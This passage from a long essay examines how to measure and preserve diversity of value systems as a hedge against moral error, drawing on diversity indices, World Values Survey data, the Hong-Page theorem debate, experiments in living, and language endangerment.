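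The choice of q matters more for the unequal portfolio discussed earlier, in which a favourite system has 81% of the resources and 19 others have 1% each. Its effective number is 20 at q = 0, about 2.8 at q = 1 and about 1.5 at q = 2. A hedger can use the first figure to see how many systems remain available to adopt, and the lower two to see how rarely people will come across anything except the favourite.

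Hill numbers treat different types as having nothing in common. In 2012, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) recounts, Leinster and Cobbold introduced a version that allows for similarity. It gives each pair of types a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The next step is to find how ordinary each type is, meaning its average similarity to a randomly chosen member of the population:

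(Zp)ᵢ = Zᵢ₁p₁ + Zᵢ₂p₂ + …

The effective number is then

D = (p₁(Zp)₁^(q−1) + p₂(Zp)₂^(q−1) + …)^(1/(1−q))

If every type is equally ordinary, this reduces to 1 divided by their shared ordinariness, as Leinster and Meckes (2015) show in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*.

Suppose ten value systems have equal shares, and each is 0.9 similar to every other. A randomly chosen person has a 10% chance of holding a given system and a 90% chance of holding one that is 0.9 similar to it. The ordinariness of each system is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, and the effective number is 1/0.91, or about 1.1. Three equal systems that are only 0.1 similar have an ordinariness of 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.4 and an effective number of 2.5, more than twice that of the ten. Even a million systems that were 0.9 similar to one another would have an effective number below 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

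This is much better than counting, but a government that tried to maximise the effective number could do harm. Suppose two value systems have nothing in common and a third is a compromise between them, with a similarity of 0.6 to each. If half the population holds each of the first two, the effective number is 2. If the population is split equally among all three, it is only about 1.7 at q = 2. Leinster and Meckes prove that the most diverse mixture is the same for every value of q, and that it can leave out some types. In this example it leaves out the people who hold the compromise, but they might be right, and their closeness to both sides might help them persuade people.

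A similarity score also doesn't show which commitments two systems share. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, illustrates this with industries that employ some of the same occupations, and the example works equally well for values. Suppose three value systems each rest on three basic commitments. In one case, all three share a single commitment, such as the belief that only humans matter. In another, each pair shares a different commitment. In both cases, any two systems share one commitment out of five, so their similarity is the same. But van Dam's measure, which is calculated over the whole set instead of pairs, is higher in the first case (2.08 against 1.89) because there are seven different commitments rather than six.

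For a hedge, the ranking should be reversed. If each commitment independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that at least one system is right about everything is 89% in the first world and 95% in the second. The first is lower because only it has a commitment that would make all three systems wrong if it were wrong.

### Measuring real populations

Researchers mostly rely on surveys to measure moral variety, because nobody has similarity scores for all the world's value systems. The largest is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered about 450,000 people in 105 countries. Its interviewers ask, for example, whether divorce is ever justifiable and which qualities children should learn at home. Each round uses a new sample, so the survey can track changes in a country but not in a particular person. It may also miss small groups, including indigenous peoples,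 whose values could be among the most distinctive.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to draw a well-known map of national cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival and security to a concern with self-expression. The map makes broad patterns easy to see, and its two dimensions can summarise national averages fairly well, accounting for about 81% of the variation in one set of 40 questions. But averages hide disagreement within a country. A country where everyone is moderately religious could appear at the same point as one divided between the devout and atheists.

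Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, make this criticism of several such scales. On the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scale of individualism, for example, Brazil scores 38 and Turkey 37, although beliefs vary much more within Brazil. Their alternative, *cultural FST*, adapts a statistic that geneticists use to compare populations. It treats survey questions like places in the genome and answers like variants of a gene:

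FST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

H_T is the chance that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and H_g is the chance that two people from the same group do. If 70% of one country and 30% of another, equally large country answer yes to a question, H_T is 0.5, H_g is 0.42 and FST is 0.16. FST would be 0 if both countries were evenly split and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no. Averaging FST over many questions gives an overall distance between the two countries.

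Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the method to 170,247 people in 80 countries, surveyed between 2005 and 2014. Because it compares whole distributions of answers, it can distinguish a divided country from a moderate one. It can also compare regions or social classes. But the overall distance depends on which questions the survey includes, and averaging across them can hide one profound disagreement among dozens of minor ones.

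Turning these distances into an effective number would also require choosing how to convert distance into similarity. Leinster and Meckes describe one formula, Z = e^(−d), where d is the distance between two types and Z is their similarity. With ten equally common societies, each 0.1 apart from the others, the effective number is about 1.1. Multiplying every distance by ten, which only changes the units, raises it to about 2.3. Comparisons that use the same units can still be informative, but the number alone doesn't measure how many value systems the world has.

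Economists often use *ethnolinguistic fractionalization* instead, the chance that two randomly chosen people in a country belong to different ethnic or language groups. It equals 1 minus the sum of the groups' squared population shares, so it contains the same information as a Hill number at q = 2. Researchers can calculate it where nobody has surveyed values, but it leaves out disparity, or how much the groups differ. A country with two equal groups scores 0.5 whether they disagree about everything or only speak different languages.

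Ancestry and language can also be misleading guides to culture. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that Hong Kong is genetically more than ten times closer to China than to Britain, yet is culturally similar to both after a century of British rule. A family tree of languages barely shows the cultural differences between Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States.

### Whether national values are diverging

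The best long-run evidence comes from 40 questions that the World Values Survey included in all seven of its rounds between 1981 and 2022, answered by 406,185 people in 76 countries. National values moved apart on average, with differences between countries growing on 27 of the 40 questions. The overall trend is modest, since an increase of one standard deviation in time went with an increase of 0.17 standard deviations in the variation between countries.

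Some changes on individual questions are much larger. The spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between each country's first survey and its latest figures, the share of people choosing obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Changes in which countries took part don't explain the trend. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were more distinctive in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s. But the 2000s and 2010s did not differ significantly from each other, so divergence seems to have slowed.

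These results count against Hanson's claim that national cultures are merging into one, at least for this period and these questions, but they don't show that the number of value systems is growing. Much of the divergence comes from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant of individual choices while other countries changed less or moved the other way. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike. Countries can move further apart on average while the number of different positions among them falls. Suppose ten countries start evenly spaced between 0 and 1 on some scale, and then five move to 0 and five to 1. The standard deviation of their positions rises from 0.32 to 0.5, while the number of different positions falls from ten to two.

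### Which differences matter for a hedge

Communities with different customs may share the same aims. One community buries its dead and another burns them, but both may be trying to show respect. Conversely, two parents may both want obedient children, one because he thinks obedience is good in itself and the other because he expects it to keep them safe. If the danger is a mistake about what ultimately matters, hedging against it requires communities with different ultimate aims. Customs are still important, partly because, as Mill argued, people may learn what an aim is worth only by seeing a community organised around it.

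Surveys record what people say, which may differ from what they believe or do. People who fear punishment may hide their dissent, so a country could have more variety than its answers suggest. Others may praise a tradition that they would never follow. Muthukrishna and colleagues accept that answers reflect personal experience and perhaps genes as well as culture, and argue that these expressed differences are what researchers really want to compare. That is reasonable for psychology, but a hedger also needs to know whether anyone lives by the answers. (AI models can fill in the same surveys, and nobody has to live by theirs.)

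It also matters whether people differ within places or between them. Ecologists calculate total diversity as the average diversity within each place multiplied by the diversity between places. Suppose half the world holds value system A, half holds B, and the two have nothing in common. The total effective number of value systems is 2 whether the two groups live apart or together. If each system has its own country, the effective number is 1 within each country and 2 between countries. If both countries contain an even mixture, the number is 2 within each country and 1 between them.

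Countries with different values can each build laws and schools around them, which gives outsiders working examples to judge. Where values differ within a country, people can hear rival arguments from their neighbours, but one side may have to live under the other's laws. A hedger has reason to want some of both kinds of variety, though they may conflict. In the World Values Survey, countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to be more distinct from the rest of the world. Disagreement within countries has no general trend, although in the United States groups of politically like-minded citizens moved further apart between 2008 and 2020.

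Every measure based on shares also ignores absolute size. Leinster and Meckes give the example of a well-mixed forest that loses half its trees in a fire without becoming any less diverse. Four completely different value systems have an effective number of 4 whether each has twenty adherents or two billion. Stirling notes that measures of disparity similarly can't distinguish a species with a viable population from one that is about to die out.

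The number of people needed to preserve a value system depends on what living by it involves. One person can preserve a belief by writing it down. A farming village that decides everything by consensus needs enough people to hold meetings, marry and raise children, and it may need its own school and control of its land. Three hundred villagers with these things could preserve more of that way of life than ten thousand admirers scattered across cities. A celibate monastery can be smaller still, but it needs a steady supply of recruits from a wider population. A better measure than a headcount would therefore record whether new members are still joining or growing up in each community and whether it controls the institutions it relies on.

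### Variety as a good in itself

So far we have treated variety as a means of finding or keeping better values. It might also be *intrinsically* valuable, or good in itself, even if nobody ever learned anything from it. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2024), Baum and Owe of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute ask whether diversity in general has this kind of value. They trace the idea back at least to Thomas Aquinas, who thought that an angel is better than a stone but that two angels are not necessarily better than one angel and one stone.

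Some of the objections Baum and Owe discuss concern groups of people. Shin thinks it would be absurd to care about the racial diversity of a gang of bank robbers or their hostages, and infers that such diversity is valuable only in certain settings, such as education. Bouville observes that prisons could achieve a better balance of men and women by locking up more women. Baum and Owe reply that a good can be real and still matter less than other goods. They conclude that many kinds of diversity have some intrinsic value, but perhaps not much compared with other things. They base this partly on intuitions that they admit are sometimes ambiguous.

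In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill gives variety a much larger role. He imagines a world called Variety, where a vast number of people live excellent lives that are all very different, and another called Homogeneity, where the same number of people live identical copies of the best of those lives. He thinks Variety is better, but most theories of population ethics imply the opposite. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member would be an improvement. The improved world would have the same levels of wellbeing as Homogeneity, so any theory based only on those levels implies that the two are equally good, and therefore that Homogeneity is better than the original Variety.

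The conclusion could matter in practice if digital minds become possible, because a civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most wellbeing from a given amount of computing power and copy it as many times as physics allows.

MacAskill's alternative, which he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, is the Saturation View. It arranges possible experiences by similarity, like colours on a wheel. Each good experience lights up a small area, and further experiences of nearly the same kind add less and less light. Suppose the value of an area is x/(1 + x), where x is the amount of wellbeing there. Ten units of wellbeing in one area are worth 10/11, or about 0.9, while one unit in each of ten separate areas is worth 10 × 1/2 = 5. (The actual theory uses a more complicated function, which rises almost in a straight line until there are a great many similar experiences.)

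MacAskill considers whether people prefer Variety only because they are hedging against a mistake about value. He agrees that hedging is sometimes wise, but still thinks Homogeneity is worse after allowing for it. He asks readers to imagine living for an extraordinarily long time, and expects most to choose a range of wonderful experiences over endless repeats of the best one, even if they could never be bored. In an EA Forum comment on MacAskill's *The Saturation View*, Paolo Lammens replies that nobody can really imagine being unable to feel bored, so the intuition still reflects the boredom that the example rules out.

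Another commenter, Tobias Häberli, objects that on this view a deeply happy life adds almost nothing if enough similar lives already exist elsewhere, perhaps on distant planets nobody can observe. An extra case of torture could likewise make the world almost no worse. MacAskill finds the theory's implications for very bad worlds hard to accept. Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from the variety. According to *The reified referent*, MacAskill answers that his claim concerns the pattern of value in the world, not what any individual experiences. Someone who thinks everything good must be good for somebody will reject that answer.

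Even if the Saturation View is true, it gives only indirect support for preserving many value systems, because it concerns variety in experiences. People who all held the same values could still live very different lives, as musicians, farmers or explorers. That world might be excellent on the Saturation View, but it would have no hedge against their shared values being wrong. Someone hedging against value error might also keep a record of a cruel value system in case it contained some insight, whereas on the Saturation View the suffering it caused would count as a loss.

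## Whether diverse groups reach better moral answers

Preserving many value systems would be worth more if people with different outlooks also reasoned better together, since they might then find values that none of them had held. Some mathematical results seem to support the idea that diverse groups reason better, and political theorists have used them to argue for including more people in public decisions. The simplest result is about guessing a number.

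### Averaging guesses

Suppose three people guess 40, 50 and 90 for a quantity whose true value is 55. Their average guess is 60, so the group's squared error is 5², or 25. Their individual squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, which average 491.7. The variance of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from the group's 60, is 466.7. The *diversity prediction theorem* connects these numbers:

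group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

25 = 491.7 − 466.7

Because variance is never negative, the group's squared error can't exceed the average individual squared error. The group may still do no better than its best member. In this example, the person who guessed 50 did as well as the group.

The equation is an identity, true of any set of guesses, and it doesn't show that adding diversity lowers a group's error. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who uses the theorem in her defence of democracy, wrote that an extra unit of diversity reduces the group's error as much as an extra unit of average ability. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, replies that the same guesses determine both terms, so nobody can assume that one stays fixed when the other changes. If the third person guesses 120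 instead of 90, the variance rises from 466.7 to 1,266.7, and the group's squared error also rises, from 25 to 225.

Averaging helps most when some people guess too high and others too low. It can't remove an error that everyone shares, and people raised in one society may well share errors, as may AI models trained on similar text. A group could also average its members' confidence in a moral claim, such as that animals have rights, but nobody could check the result against a known answer.

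### The Hong-Page theorem

A better-known result concerns searching for a solution. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine a set of possible solutions, such as designs for a petrol engine, each with a definite value. A problem solver is a search rule that leads from any starting point to a particular stopping point. The solver's ability is the average value of its stopping points. When solvers work together, one can start where another stopped, and the group stops only at a solution that none of its members can leave. Hong and Page make these assumptions:

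- A search never ends at a worse solution than it started from, and a solver who searches again from its own stopping point stays there.
- The problem is difficult, so no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- The solvers are diverse, in the sense that for every solution except the best, at least one solver moves on from it.
- One solver has greater ability than any other.

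Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Solver 1 can move from the solution worth 1/4 to the one worth 1/2, and from 3/4 to 1. Solver 2 can only move from 1/2 to 3/4, and solver 3 can only move from 1/4 to 1/2. Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 reaches a value of 3/4, and the other two reach 11/16 each. But if solver 1 starts at 1/4, it gets stuck at 1/2, and so would a hundred copies of it. If solver 2 joins in, it moves the group from 1/2 to 3/4, and solver 1 can then reach the best solution.

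Hong and Page's model draws solvers at random from such a population and can draw the same solver any number of times. They proved that, with probability one, there is some group size and some larger pool size for which a random group beats an equally large group of the pool's best performers. As the random group grows, it becomes almost certain to include somebody who can improve on each imperfect solution, and so to find the best one. As the pool grows, it gains enough copies of the single best solver to fill every place in the selected group. The copies all get stuck at the same solutions, so together they do no better than one.

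Diversity's benefit to group problem solving differs from its benefit in the portfolio argument, which depends on somebody already being right. Page, in *Making the Difference*, writes that the gains in problem solving come "not through portfolio effects but from superadditivity", meaning that tools can achieve more together than separately. If the same were true of moral inquiry, diversity could help people reach the right values even if no existing community holds them.

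Hong and Page also ran a simulation. They placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different step lengths, from 1 to 12, and tried them in a fixed order, moving clockwise whenever a step led to a higher value. It stopped when none of its steps helped. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such solvers. These are the average scores over 50 trials, including one version with steps of up to 20:

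| Group size and longest step | Best performers | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best performers had similar lists of steps, so they tended to get stuck at the same points. But the members of the random groups were almost as capable. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about groups in which some members are far less capable than others.

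### Thompson's critique and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as published and trivial once corrected. It was false because a solver could satisfy the diversity assumption by moving to another solution of equal value, which doesn't help the group. Forbidding ties fixes this, but according to Thompson, the corrected theorem shows only that a group containing everybody beats many copies of one imperfect member.

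She illustrates the proof with six kinds of solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws pick the random group, which will almost certainly include all six kinds. Ten thousand throws make up the pool, and its best fifty members will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver. An employer with six applicants can't hire fifty copies of the best one. Treating group members as copies also suits algorithms better than people. Ten copies of one algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people would probably divide up the work.

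Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness. When she chose groups that scored as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. That measure counts the places where two solvers' lists differ. She points out that one could just as well call it a measure of hostility and conclude that members of a good team should hate one another.

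Daniel Kuehn argues in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that her mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. He finds her discussion of randomness valuable, but the philosopher Daniel Singer disputes it. Grim, Singer and colleagues explain in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the outcome depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page's measure treats the lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues built groups to cover as many different step lengths as possible, those groups beat the random ones by a wide margin.

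This answers Thompson's criticism of the simulation, where having a wide range of things to try does seem to explain the random groups' success, but it doesn't answer her criticism of the theorem. Romaniega develops that criticism by showing that, under Hong and Page's assumptions, a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the right answer and almost certainly includes the best solver. He then proves a rival theorem in which discussion ends in deadlock if one member reverses another's change. Nobody in his able group ever makes a solution worse, but one solver in his diverse group does so from one starting point. That is enough for the diverse group to get stuck sometimes, while the able group always finds the best solution.

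Romaniega claims only that a small change to the assumptions reverses the slogan "diversity trumps ability", not that his theorem describes real societies. The theorem gives a reason to exclude people who make things worse, but it still relies on differences among the members of the able group. Whenever that group faces a solution that not all its members know how to improve, exactly one of them has an improvement to offer.

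### When expertise wins

Hong and Page's simulation is also odd in that being good at one problem doesn't make a solver good at the next. Because neighbouring points have unrelated values, the step lengths that work best on one circle are no better than average on another. Grim and colleagues suggest that the top performers were merely the luckiest, and that a real expert should do well on new problems of the same kind.

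They first confirmed the original result with groups of nine. The random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 trials, averaging 94.82 against 92.53 for the best performers. They then smoothed the circle by assigning random values to only some of the points and joining these with straight lines, so that nearby solutions had similar values. Solvers who did well on one smooth circle tended to do well on others. When the average gap between the random points was more than about four, groups of the best performers won narrowly. At a gap of six, they averaged 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.756 for random groups.

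Random groups regained the lead when solvers could take much longer steps. They also did better when members all searched at once and then moved to the best point anyone had found, instead of taking turns. Groups that mixed experts and random solvers often beat both all-expert and all-random groups. Outside this model, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities and individual ability mattered more for hard technical problems.

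Grim and colleagues conclude that diversity sometimes beats ability, and that applying this to a real institution requires studying the problems it faces. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, reaches the more sceptical conclusion that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability. For moral questions, nobody knows even roughly how smooth the problem is. If slightly fairer laws are usually slightly better, experienced reformers may be worth more than a wide range of outlooks. Variety may matter more if a half-finished reform is often worse than either the old arrangement or the new one.

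### Dividing up the search

Philosophers of science have asked a related question about how a community should divide its efforts between rival approaches. In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Philip Kitcher argued that a community may need some of its members to pursue theories that look less promising. Suppose ten researchers can choose between approaches A and B, at most one of which can succeed. If all ten work on A, the more promising approach, it has a 60% chance of success. If seven work on A and three on B, A has a 56% chance and B has a 24% chance, so the community has an 80% chance of success.

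Kitcher argued that ambition can solve this problem. If one member of the successful team wins a prize, each of ten researchers on A has a 6% chance of winning. After the split, each has an 8% chance whichever approach they work on, so selfish researchers have a reason to spread out. Moral dissenters seldom have such an incentive. Early opponents of slavery were more likely to face ridicule than to win prizes, so a society that wants moral dissenters may have to protect or reward them deliberately.

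Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) modelled research as exploring a hilly landscape, where each location is an approach and its height is that approach's significance. "Followers" preferred approaches others had tried successfully, while "mavericks" avoided any approach others had tried. Mavericks discovered much more, and a few of them also made the followers more productive. Alexander, Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015) identified errors behind these conclusions and argued that deliberately seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy. The model is therefore weak support for preserving eccentrics, though it shows how they could help people who never become eccentrics themselves.

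In models published in 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman studied how communication within a group affects what it learns. For example, doctors might be choosing between an old treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently seems better, and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If every doctor hears about every result, a run of bad luck with the new treatment can persuade all of them to drop it, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two others, some miss the bad news and keep testing the new treatment. Zollman found that the less connected community settled on the better treatment more often, but took longer.

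His historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, most researchers abandoned the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later showed that less communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, such as when the treatments are nearly equal or there is little data. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* cites several studies in which sparser networks did better, especially on complex tasks.

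*Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports simulations of groups whose members differ in ability or knowledge. People with different abilities did best when they mixed, but people with different knowledge did best in the long run when neighbours knew similar things, because this preserved more variety across the whole network. That result favours separate communities with some contact between them over one thoroughly mixed population.

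Moral inquiry could stop too early in the way Zollman describes. If everyone hears that a commune without private property has collapsed, people may give up on the idea even if the commune failed only because it was badly run. Close contact between communities can therefore stop people from gathering evidence, as well as spread mistakes. However, Zollman's model supports only temporary variety, because doctors who never agreed would keep giving some patients the worse treatment.

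### What moral dissenters don't share

All of these models assume that people can recognise a better result. Hong and Page's solvers disagree about where to search but agree on how good each solution is, and Zollman's doctors all want their patients to recover. But people with different value systems often disagree about what makes a result better.

In Romaniega's example, if solver 2 thinks the third solution is worse than the second, solver 2 never takes the step that solver 1 needed, and the group stays at the second solution. If solver 2's ranking is instead the exact reverse of solver 1's, each will try to undo whatever the other does. Solver 2 then looks very diverse, but the diversity doesn't help the group find anything.

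Moral realism alone doesn't fix the argument. Even if there is a true ranking of societies, the theorem assumes that solvers move up it, and people can sincerely mistake a worse society for a better one. If, as Parfit claims, people under ideal conditions would have similar beliefs about what matters, the theorem might apply to people under those conditions. But it still couldn't be evidence that actual people with opposed values will improve one another's judgement.

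In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore uses the Hong-Page theorem to argue that inclusive discussion followed by majority vote tends to produce better decisions than rule by a few. She argues that because nobody can predict which problems a country will face, the easiest way to have the right way of thinking available is to include everybody. She wants randomly selected citizens to replace elected representatives. The diversity she defends is cognitive, meaning different ways of understanding and predicting the world. She excludes different values or goals, which she thinks would get in the way of solving a problem together.

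Romaniega objects that if we don't know what problems we will face, we also don't know who will make things worse, so this uncertainty could equally justify requiring some competence. He also finds a contradiction in Landemore's argument, because she accepts that discussion rarely ends in unanimity, but the theorem's assumptions guarantee it. These objections show that the theorem can't establish that democracy makes good decisions, though they don't show that it makes bad ones. The theorem gives the least support on moral questions, where Landemore's restriction removes the differences that someone hedging against value error wants to preserve.

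The philosopher Gerald Gaus gave this problem its fullest treatment in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). For Gaus, a perspective on justice includes standards for judging societies, a view of which features of a society matter, and a sense of which societies resemble one another. People who share standards but see different resemblances can help one another as Hong and Page's solvers do, because a reform that looks remote to one person may look like a short step to another. Yet someone who sees society very differently will usually judge it differently too. A society looking for perfect justice therefore needs people with different perspectives to find it, but the more their perspectives differ, the less they agree on what it is.

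Gaus also argued that people judge societies much like their own more reliably than very different ones. Pursuing a distant ideal might mean giving up sure improvements now for a future that nobody understands well. He concluded that a diverse society should stop pursuing any single ideal and settle on moral rules that people with many ideals can live under. Groups could then look for justice in their own ways and learn from others whose perspectives are close enough to their own to be useful.

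This is a serious limit on diversity as a method of inquiry, but people rarely disagree completely. Two people who disagree about God may both think that needless pain is bad, and each may notice pain that the other has overlooked. A dissenter can also expose a false factual belief or an inconsistency without sharing the majority's aims. Diverse groups are most likely to do well on moral questions where their members' values partly overlap.

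### What would count as a moral experiment

If communities don't share a measure of what is better, they need some other way to learn from Mill's experiments of living. Elizabeth Anderson suggests one in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), where she treats Mill's own life as an experiment. His father and Jeremy Bentham brought him up on the theory that pleasures differ only in quantity, and trained him to find happiness in reforming society. At twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted happened at once, realised he wouldn't, and became depressed. Poetry helped him recover. Anderson argues that Mill's later view, that some pleasures are better in kind, could explain both the depression and the recovery, while Bentham's theory could explain neither.

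On her account, people test a conception of the good by living according to it and seeing whether it makes sense of their experience. They don't need to share a standard with outsiders to do this. Mill's education, for example, failed by standards he accepted himself. But his case alone is weak evidence. His depression as a young man might have come from overwork or a cold father, and a follower of Bentham could have blamed the way Mill was taught without giving up the theory.

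Muldoon, in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living* (2015), applies the division of labour to experiments in living. A few people risk trying an unusual way of life, and everyone else can learn from the results. An experiment can then be useful without revealing the best life for everybody, since others may copy only part of it, perhaps for reasons the experimenters would reject.

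An experimental result in ethics would have to be able to surprise the people who hold the values being tested. They should say in advance what they expect life under those values to be like, live that way long enough to find out, and be free to stop. If many of them then give it up for reasons they can explain, and people in similar communities do the same, that is evidence against at least part of the value system. A community's bankruptcy isn't enough evidence by itself, unless its values promised prosperity.

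The Israeli kibbutzim come fairly close to this. In many of them, children slept in communal houses apart from their parents, partly to free women from domestic work and to raise children who were loyal to the community. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, nearly all of these kibbutzim moved the children back home, largely because parents wanted them there. Members who had accepted the ideal, many of whom had grown up with it, decided that the sacrifice was too great. But Israel had also become richer and more individualistic, so influences from outside the kibbutzim may explain some of the change. The result is also evidence only against this way of pursuing equality.

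A community's success is harder to interpret than its failure. Members may say they are content because they have adjusted to life there or know nothing else, and the discontented may have already left. Interviewing people who left would help, as would comparing those who moved in each direction between two communities.

Experiments of this kind also work better for questions about how to live than for questions about who matters. Suppose two similar towns flourish for a century, one eating meat and the other not. The second town's success would show that people can live well without meat, which would remove one defence of factory farming. But the townspeople's happiness can't settle how much the animals' suffering counts.

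## Language and cultural extinction as a precedent for permanent loss

When kibbutz parents gave up communal sleeping for their children, they could go back to having them sleep at home, as nearly everyone around them still did. Correcting a mistake is harder if the alternative has died out. Languages offer some of the best evidence about whether such losses are permanent, because linguists have counted languages for decades and several communities have tried to revive their own. The evidence is indirect, though, because a language isn't a value system.

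### How many languages are endangered

Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. Of these, 482 are supported by governments, schools or the media, 3,462 are stable without such support, and 3,226 (45%) are endangered, according to Daily Thanthi's *உலகளவில் 3,226 மொழிகள் அழியும் அபாயம்*. Ethnologue's *How many languages are endangered?* explains that a language becomes endangered when its users begin to teach and speak a more dominant one to the community's children. UNESCO puts the endangered share at about 40%, according to Anadolu Agency's *Kaybolan Dillerden Dijital Geleceğe* (2026). ICCROM's *UNESCO World Atlas of Languages* reports that UNESCO's atlas covers 8,324 documented languages, of which around 7,000 are still in use.

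The totals depend partly on definitions. Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026) explains that Ethnologue counts a language as living if a community still identifies with it, even if nobody speaks it as a first language. Ethnologue's *Welcome to the 27th edition* adds that the total changes as linguists learn more, so small differences between editions are weak evidence of how fast languages are dying.

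in.gr's *Πού βρίσκονται οι πιο απειλούμενες γλώσσες στον κόσμο;* (2026) cites earlier Ethnologue figures that put the number of native speakers of endangered languages at 88.1 million, about 1% of the world's population. It also reports that 463 languages had fewer than 100 native speakers and 110 had fewer than ten.

In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2021), Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues compared 6,511 languages on 51 possible predictors of endangerment, from population and education policy to roads and climate. They accounted for the tendency of related or neighbouring languages to be similarly endangered. Their best model explained 34% of the variation in endangerment. Worldwide, languages were more endangered if they had fewer native speakers, more roads nearby, more endangered neighbours, or a national population with more years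 of schooling. They were less endangered if they bordered many other languages.

The team then estimated how long the remaining native speakers of each declining language would live. Without intervention, the rate of loss would at least triple within 40 years, and more than 1,500 languages would lose their last native speakers by 2100. The estimate leaves out languages that children learn normally now but may stop learning later, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, because the estimate assumes that no community reverses the decline.

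Having few speakers does not by itself mean a language will die out. Bromham and colleagues mention Neko and Mato, two languages of Papua New Guinea that are secure with only hundreds of speakers each. Domari has over a quarter of a million speakers but is endangered because too few children are learning it.

### Why parents stop passing on a language

A community can lose its language while its members survive and prosper. According to Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages*, speakers start using a second language, parents begin to use only that language with their children, and eventually nobody speaks the older one as a first language. News.ru's *Названо пугающее число языков, находящихся под угрозой исчезновения* reports that linguists have observed migrant families completing this change by the third generation.

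Bromham and colleagues think roads contribute to language loss because they link remote communities to commerce and central government, which operate in a larger language. Contact with other languages doesn't usually cause loss by itself, since people can learn a neighbour's language and keep their own. But a farmer who takes a construction job may need the larger language every day, and his children may come to associate it with money and success. Schools can have a similar effect by teaching and examining children in the national language, and some have punished children for speaking their own. Laws promising minority-language education were not associated with less endangerment, perhaps because schools apply them unevenly.

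The evidence on schooling comes from national averages, so it can't show what a particular village's school does. But researchers found the same pattern within one remote Indigenous community in northern Australia. These results suggest that contact between communities of similar standing threatens the diversity of value systems less than dependence on one much richer centre does.

A language can also disappear when every family would prefer to keep it. Suppose 100 families live in a valley. A family that passes on the local language loses 6 points because its child has less time for the national language, but gains 0.1 points for every other family that also passes it on. If all of them do, each family gains 9.9 points, for a net gain of 3.9. Then a road opens and 45 families move away. Each remaining family now gains only 5.4 points and loses 6, so it has a reason to stop. Every family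 that stops makes the language less useful to the others, and no single family can save it by continuing to pass it on.

### What disappears with a language

In *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge* (2021), Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte examined 12,495 medicinal uses of plants recorded among Indigenous peoples of North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea. Over 75% of these uses appeared in only one language. Most of the languages were threatened but most of the plants were not, so people could forget a remedy even where the plant survived.

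Records of remedies known in only one language probably overstate how much knowledge depends on a single language. Speakers of a neighbouring language may know the same remedy without any researcher having asked them, and a grandmother can teach her grandchildren in Spanish how to use a plant. A remedy's uniqueness also doesn't show that it works. But if young people stop learning from their elders as they change language, much of this knowledge could disappear within a generation.

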